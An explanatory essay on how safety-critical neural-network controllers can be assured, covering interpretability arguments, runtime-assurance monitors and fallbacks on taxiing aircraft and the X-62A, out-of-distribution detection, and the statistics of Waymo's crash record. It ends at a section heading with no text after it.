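In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She points out that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right about the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when. She proposes using models simple enough to understand directly, and not deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

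Rudin's argument is strongest when a model's inputs are a few meaningful quantities. A landing-distance network takes inputs such as speed, weight and wind, so her rule would require Embraer to show that no interpretable model is accurate and small enough. Her rule is much harder to apply to driving from camera images, where engineers have no simple model that performs as well as a large network. A strict requirement to understand the controller would currently exclude models like Alpamayo from the road.

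The opposing view is that good evidence of behaviour is enough. Aviation authorities license pilots after training, examinations and test flights, without knowing how their brains recognise a runway. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used aspirin as an example to argue for judging medical AI systems by their demonstrated accuracy and reliability instead of demanding explanations.

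The comparisons with pilot examinations and drug trials are weaker than they look. Examiners know enough about how people generalise to assume that a pilot who avoids an obstruction marked with cones will also avoid one without cones, whereas the driving model PlanT 2.0 failed when the cones were absent. Drug trials, like other tests, have limited scope, because their results apply only to patients like those in the trial. A harmful drug also usually affects patients one at a time, while every car with the same frozen model has the same fault.

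These arguments support broader testing and close monitoring, but they do not show that understanding is indispensable. Researchers discovered PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones by testing the model, without any explanation from it. Requiring explanations could even reduce safety if authorities accepted convincing but unfaithful ones in place of such tests.

Regulators have kept some flexibility in how much explanation they require. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will require applicants to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, so oversight alone may be enough. In a paper for ICAO, EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

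### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a network instead of relying on its written explanations. For example, engineers might find an internal signal that rises whenever traffic cones are in view, suppress it, and run the model again. If the car no longer steers around an obstruction, they have evidence that it relied on the cones, regardless of its written explanation. This evidence is stronger than a written explanation because the engineers changed a suspected cause and observed the effect. They also know which real-world test to run next.

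In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list such "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven kinds a safety case can use, alongside test results, formal proofs and operating data. But they also say that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so a safety argument cannot rest fully on understanding the components. This is too pessimistic about individual mechanisms, which researchers can sometimes identify and test, but nobody can give the complete causal account of a large network that certification would need.

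An engineer can reject a model after finding one dangerous mechanism, but approving it takes more than finding a good one. Even if the engineer shows that the network's internal pedestrian signal causes braking in a thousand scenes, another mechanism could override it in fog. Ruling this out would require accounting for everything else in the network that affects braking, which is the same problem that prevents developers from tracing weights to requirements. No current method comes close to doing this for a model with 34 billion parameters.

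Bezzecchi and colleagues write that when a model's logic cannot be fully understood, EASA's approach calls for additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. For a driving model, these measures would have to work even when the model's written explanation is wrong.

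## Guarding a taxiing aircraft's neural network with a monitor and a fallback

In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor checks a learned controller while it runs and switches control to a verified fallback when it detects a threat to safety. Developers then do not have to show that the controller is right in every situation, as long as the monitor and fallback stop its mistakes from causing harm.

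*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network, guarded by a monitor and a fallback, guided a taxiing aircraft. Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, built the demonstration with three research partners on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### The taxiing experiment

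The network used camera images to estimate how far left or right of the centreline the aircraft was. The steering relied on this estimate, so an error could take the aircraft off the pavement.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examined how such a network behaves without a guard. It tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that used a camera on the right wing. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers simulated 30-second runs with different starting positions, times of day and types of cloud, and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed beyond this limit.

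The guard in Cofer's demonstration had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily, since an aircraft standing on a runway is also a hazard. The guard used four monitors and could give three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover.

| Monitor | What it does | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
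| GPS | Adds up measured velocity to track the distance from the centreline | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate | If neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data | To return to normal after slowing or halting |

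A selector chose the most trustworthy position estimate, and a contingency manager turned it into a command. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs and gives no failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

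### From sorting lists to flying aircraft

The idea is older than today's neural networks. According to Crenshaw (2008), in 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. They also give it a time limit and check that its result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. The slow program sorts the list if the result is late or wrong, so the final output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

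Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the fallback could still stabilise the system after the command is carried out, and allows the command if it could.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

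Aviation also has a precedent for mixing assurance levels. Sha describes a flight guidance system, certified only to level C, that gives commands to an autopilot certified to level A. The same arrangement might let a neural network that can reach only level C serve as part of a more critical function.

### When the guard has to take over

A simple vehicle shows how to calculate the switching point. It travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle, the brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds, and they then slow it at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

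10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

to stop. A guard that waited until the gap was exactly 15 metres could be too late, because it only checks the gap once per control cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers a metre between checks. The guard must therefore brake at any check where the gap is less than 16 metres, since it might be below 15 at the next one.

Even 16 metres is enough only if the learned controller holds its speed during that cycle. If it could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle would be moving at 10.3 metres per second by the next check and would need about 15.8 metres to stop. With the distance covered before that check, the switching point becomes about 16.8 metres. The guard has to allow for the worst command the network could give, because nobody has verified that the network will avoid it.

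The taxiing guard also predicted where the aircraft would stop. For example, an aircraft 1 metre from the centreline and pointing 3 degrees away from it is inside a 1.5-metre limit, but during a 15-metre stop it would drift another 0.8 metres sideways and end up outside the limit.

The general rule depends on the set of recoverable states, those from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The vehicle's state is its gap and speed, and it is recoverable if the gap is at least the stopping distance. A vehicle moving towards a wall 2 metres away at 10 metres per second has not crashed, but it is outside the set because it cannot brake in time.

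For aircraft, the set is usually too complicated to write down. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate it as they go:

1. Start from the present state and simulate the fallback manoeuvre for a fixed time.
2. Find the smallest safety margin along the way, such as the lowest height above a permitted floor.
3. Check that the manoeuvre ends in a state where the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.
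4. Take the smaller of the margin along the way and the margin at the end. If it is zero or more, the present state is recoverable.

The safety proof is short. If the system starts in a recoverable state, and the guard allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state, the fallback is always available. This holds for any learned controller, including one that behaves randomly, but only if the guard's estimate of the state is accurate, it predicts the motion correctly and it acts in time.

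### Detecting unfamiliar images

Unlike the other three, the confidence monitor in the taxiing experiment looked for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the network's training data. Such a detector is attractive because it might give a warning before the network's mistake moves the aircraft.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show what a detector might have to find. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data would miss this failure, because the sign would resemble that data.

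As with overrun warnings, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when the event is rare. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is new, and a detector catches 95% of new frames and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million frames:

- 100 are new, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At ten frames per second, there would be a false alarm about every ten seconds, so a monitor that halted the aircraft at each one would make the aircraft useless. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

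Developers can require several flagged frames in a row before switching to the fallback, because fog or a dirty lens lasts much longer than a tenth of a second. But errors cluster here too, as they do for the landing-distance network, so a harmless shadow that triggers one false flag will probably trigger the next few.

Cofer's design avoids most of this problem by using the confidence monitor mainly to decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing. A false alarm then only prolongs a delay. If the monitor wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, the position monitors are still running.

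A detector can't recognize some new inputs as new from the image alone. If someone knocks the camera slightly sideways, its pictures of the runway may still look ordinary while the network calculates the wrong position from them. Suppose half of all new frames are indistinguishable from familiar ones. A detector that flags 1% of familiar frames will also flag 1% of those, so even if it catches all the rest, it finds only 50.5% of new frames.

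A detector learned from examples is also limited because its training data cannot contain every kind of novelty. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in several general settings no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn a good detector, although it is possible under narrower assumptions. A developer who offers a detector as safety evidence therefore has to say which kinds of novelty it covers. This also applies to detectors that use the network's internal state, as the CoinRun agents that asked for help too late showed.

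Another approach is to check the network's behaviour instead of the novelty of its inputs. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* formally analyses a taxiing system to derive conditions on the network's behaviour under which the whole system is safe. A monitor can then check those conditions during operation. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA, combines monitoring with statistical analysis to help such a network meet EASA's objectives.

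### Guards on fighter jets and drones

The best-known guard of this kind in flight, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, protects human pilots. Collisions with the ground are the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to Singletary and colleagues, partly because hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or make them unconscious. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes the system as autonomy based on known rules, in contrast to the learned agents the Air Force has begun to test.

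Those agents made 12 flights in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in December 2022, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. An official credited the aircraft's "safety trip" system with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. A major attraction of runtime assurance is that developers can change the learned part without having to establish its safety from scratch each time. Cofer describes a similar goal for ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard that covers such guards on unmanned aircraft. Its developers want the FAA to accept changes to the complex component without recertifying the whole vehicle.

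The X-62A later flew practice dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Edwards AFB reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

These flights are weaker evidence for the guard than they seem, because the team had other protections. DARPA (2023) reports that a safety pilot was on board during the early flights to take control if anything went wrong. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested the agents for compliance with safety requirements, including collision avoidance. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. One flight cannot show how often a pilot or an automatic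 guard would have to step in.

Singletary and colleagues tested a guard on the X-62A more directly in September 2024, but with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Instead of switching to it abruptly, the guard blended it with the pilot's commands:

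command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Here λ is close to 0 when the safety margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. The guard kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits in every test, even when it had to roll the aircraft against the pilot's commands. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls' response was more complicated than the guard's model of it.

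Evidence for guards over neural networks comes mostly from simulations and small drones. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a guard over a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A. After tuning, the guard prevented violations of the set limits. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to test learned controllers meant for inspecting spacecraft. In NASA flight tests described by Ancel (2024), guards on small drones detected hazards and triggered manoeuvres in response.

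For larger aircraft, developers still add a human backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation behind another. The guard would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time.

Automated taxiing has not reached certification either. Boeing and EASA formed a partnership to explore what rules such systems need. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated one of these systems on a Cessna Caravan. In August 2025, automated taxiing was still on the research and innovation programme of an EASA conference (EASA, 2025).

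### Is it enough to certify the guard?

Even in Sha's account, the authority must examine more than a small monitor before it can accept an opaque network, though the case for runtime assurance is often put as if certifying the guard were enough. The authority must establish that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the guard, that the fallback always runs in time, and that the fallback works despite the faults it may meet. If the network and guard share a processor, for instance, the network must not be able to use up the guard's computing time.

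A guard that gets obstacle positions from the same network that steers the vehicle will miss whatever the network misses. The usual remedy is to give the guard independent sensors, and the taxiing guard did have GPS and inertial measurements. But it also used the camera-based estimate to correct the GPS position, and could use that estimate to start the inertial one. If the vision software misidentified another painted line as the centreline, the error could spread to all three estimates. The inertial monitor could not run for long without being corrected, because an error of only 0.02 metres per second squared in the measured sideways acceleration grows to a position error of 1.5 metres in about 12 seconds.

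A monitor can locate the centreline without relying on the network, because the line is fixed and engineers can store its position in a database. Pedestrians and baggage carts move, so their positions can't be stored this way. Radar or lidar could detect an object without identifying it, which may be enough to trigger braking. But if the right response depends on what the object is, the monitor may need perception as complex as the network's. Cofer also questions whether developers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

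Some researchers make the guard itself more complex. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus (2020) trained the switching rule by trial and error, and the learned rule consistently outperformed one designed by people. It may be a better guard, but an authority would once again have to certify a learned component.

An accurate guard can still rely on a wrong prediction. If the road is slippery and the vehicle in the earlier example slows at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second when the guard starts braking 15 metres away. Engineers can assume the worst road they expect, but the guard will then brake earlier on every other road. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (*Neural Barriers*, 2026) instead update the guard's model during flight and add a margin for its remaining uncertainty. They tried this on a 38-gram drone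 in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability and under assumptions about how smoothly conditions change, and part of the updated model is a neural network.

In some situations no safe fallback exists. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and stopping may be dangerous even on a road. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of an autonomous ship in 20 cases outside its design domain. The system responded by avoiding the most dangerous situations, for example with a crash stop. It met its safety requirements in 14 cases and found no acceptable controller in the other six. The requirements were also very lenient. One was only that the probability of a near collision over the next 50 situations stay below 95%.

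Defenders of runtime assurance can answer that a good guard acts while it can still keep the vehicle safe, which is the purpose of the recoverable set. But this can require very cautious driving. If a person might step out from behind a van 6 metres ahead, the vehicle in the example could go no faster than about 5.6 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour). Someone has to decide which surprises the guard must allow for, because allowing for all of them may leave the vehicle hardly able to move.

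Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Blending their commands does not fully prevent this. When the pilot of the X-62A kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the balance between pilot and guard shifted. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the guard more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. With a guard that switches, engineers can set a higher threshold for returning control than for taking it. For example, the vehicle might brake when the gap falls below 16 metres and release the brakes only once the gap exceeds 25 metres. Engineers can also require the fallback to run for a minimum time.

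A guard also enforces only the limits its designers gave it. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the X-62A tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow to prevent this.

The guard is still useful despite these problems, but they mean that the network's quality matters too. Suppose the guard has to intervene once in 1,000 hours and fails in one intervention in a million. The combined system would then cause an accident about once in a billion hours, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. This is much easier to demonstrate than a billion-hour rate for the network alone. Engineers can measure a rate of one in 1,000 hours by testing, and they can support the guard's much lower failure rate with analysis and proof because the guard is simpler.

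However, if unfamiliar conditions mean the guard has to intervene every ten hours, the accident rate becomes a hundred times higher, even though the guard is unchanged. The rate may be higher still if the network and guard fail together, for example because fog causes errors in the network and also obscures the guard's sensors. An authority that certifies the guard therefore needs evidence of how often it will have to intervene in real use.

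## What Waymo's crash record can and cannot prove

Some advocates of driverless cars argue that nobody needs to understand a system if its record is good enough, just as doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest published record. That record is now long enough for researchers to learn a good deal about injuries, but much less about deaths.

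### The figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
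|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The reductions have been stable. Three months earlier, after just over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82%.

The count of three serious crashes could be partly luck. An exact calculation for random counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the long-run average over this distance, which is 85% to 99% below the human figure of 58. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap, but these intervals are calculated as if the human figure were exactly right, and most of the dispute is about that figure.

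### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles, then makes two adjustments.

Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often, so the company weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

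It also matters whether a comparison counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles is just as safe as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this problem by counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

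Waymo's papers on the method, covering 7.1 million and later 56.7 million miles, passed peer review, but company employees co-wrote them. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that would or might have been reported, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. Their crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

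For injury crashes the two methods agree remarkably well on the reduction, though not on the rates behind it:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all areas, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, all areas, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

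In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is five times as high as the institute's. Part of the difference comes from the correction for unreported crashes, and much of the rest probably comes from the weighting, since Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. When they counted all reportable crashes there, with or without injuries, Waymo's advantage shrank to 35%. So the overall conclusion holds when the method changes, but a figure for one city is less reliable.

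Some groups of crashes were also too small to support many firm conclusions. Teoh and colleagues counted three collisions with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's longer record has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who were unconvinced for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said in January that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, addresses part of this complaint, but it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own reports for the crash descriptions.

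Another check is to ask who caused the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

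The comparison with human drivers excludes that crash because nothing hit the Waymo. The human data have the same gap, because police records leave out untouched vehicles. But if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do, by stopping where no person would, the comparison won't show the difference. Two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so the effect on the total is probably small.

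### How far a car must drive without a death

Serious injuries are common enough to count, but deaths are so rare that even a perfect record says little at first. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of getting through n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

If this probability is only 5%, a car that does get through n miles has done something that a car with rate r would rarely manage. One can then say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

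n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

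When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Each death raises the distance needed. The same reasoning, extended to records that are not perfect, gives:

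| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more miles of driving than showing that the rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles for a fleet about as safe as human drivers.

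### The deaths so far

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars, and the Waymo does not appear to have started any of them. In January 2025, a Waymo was hit in a seven-car crash in San Francisco. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. On 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a man crossing the street and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour.

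Only the two crashes from 2025 fall within the 271 million miles. There can hardly be many others in that period, because Waymo's category of serious crashes, which includes deaths, contains only about three crashes.

For Zipper, Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got one per 64 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo looked worse than the average driver. By June 2026, the same calculation gave one fatal crash per 136 million miles, and Waymo looked much better. The cars may not have improved in between, because with only two fatal crashes, either result could easily be chance.

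The division also has the unit problem described above, because the San Francisco crash counts fully against Waymo, while national statistics would spread the one death over the mileage of all seven vehicles. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. On the same kinds of road in their four cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes by June instead of two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

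This is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and doesn't account for differences between districts. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

Serious crashes fell by about 95%, but this does not show that deaths fell as much. By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones, whereas only about one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, but they do not support the idea that deaths fall at the same rate as injuries. A cautious robotaxi may avoid most ordinary collisions and still be hit by someone driving fast enough to kill.

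### Why the argument fails for a billion hours

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets it requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single unit 340,000 years of nonstop operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years.

Two papers from 1993 made this the standard argument against proving extreme reliability by testing. One of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also explains why engineers can't avoid the problem by writing several versions of a program, showing by testing that each is moderately reliable, and multiplying the failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same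 inputs, and testing for independence at such low failure rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue that if an observer starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify expecting roughly another thousand, but nowhere near a billion.

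Waymo's record would fall far short of the aviation limit even if it contained no deaths. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. With no failures, that would support a rate of one per 4.5 million hours, about 220 times the aviation limit. Operating experience can provide enough evidence for cars because human drivers set a much lower standard. At 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about one per 3 million hours.

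### What could make the next miles different

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Waymo changes its software often, and in October 2026 it announced a new version of one of its vehicles, the Ojai (Waymo, 2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology, and that it reviews every release before using it. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the programme has done. But pooled data are much weaker evidence about the version an authority would be asked to approve, especially because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in new conditions.

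Even if Waymo's crash record restarted from zero after each software update, an update that made its cars as dangerous as human drivers would show up in the injury data within a week or two. In a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo has about three. A similar change in fatal crashes would take much longer to detect, because at the human rate a fleet of this size would be in a fatal crash only about once every 11 weeks.

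The same question applies to new places, because the comparison covers only surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow. Waymo has driven too little on freeways to include them. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of those involving human drivers. But Waymo's advantage has held up as it moved into new cities. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, considers this consistency across locations a strength. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta, which Waymo also points out, means little, because human drivers would have averaged about 1.2 over the same distance and had none about 30% of the time.

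The crash record also reflects help from remote workers, whom the cars can contact for information in uncertain situations. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims mean little without information on this help. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That is some reassurance about the quality of the help, but it doesn't show how the cars would do with less of it. The existing record might no longer apply if each worker had to look after twice as many cars.

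Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, however, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

A harder problem is that the formula treats crashes as independent events. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share software, so one defect can affect all of them. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported a recall of 3,791 cars, and the regulator estimated that every one had the defect. In April 2026, the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all at once in Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Millions of ordinary miles provide very little evidence about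 the risk of such an event, because if it happens once in ten years, a five-year record will probably not contain it.

### Adding evidence from before the road

The formula leaves out everything engineers know about a system except its mileage. Bayesian methods combine that mileage with earlier evidence. An analyst starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, then adjusts it according to how well that rate predicts the later results.

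Suppose Waymo is involved in fatal crashes either at the human rate, with about six expected by June 2026, or at a fifth of that rate, with about 1.2 expected. Exactly two fatal crashes are nearly five times as probable at the lower rate. An analyst who began with even odds should now be 83% sure that the lower rate is the true one. One who began 90% sure should now be 98% sure, and one who began 10% sure should be only 35% sure.

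The starting point affects the result, so someone has to justify it. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have proposed a conservative version of the method for autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some limit. The method then assumes the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with that belief. This can reduce the mileage needed for cars. It can't establish the billion-hour claim from only a few million hours of operation, because the assessor would already have to be almost certain that the claim was true.

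Simulation is one source of earlier evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to react. The test has the advantage of concentrating on deadly situations, which are rare in ordinary driving, but human drivers had created all of them. It doesn't cover situations that only a robotaxi would create, such as a car stopped in a freeway lane because it had reached the edge of its permitted area.

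Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, based on a safety case built from tests, simulation and analysis, and uses the crash record only as a later check. This order is unavoidable because a new system has no crash record, so operating experience cannot justify its first driverless mile.

### Whether waiting costs lives

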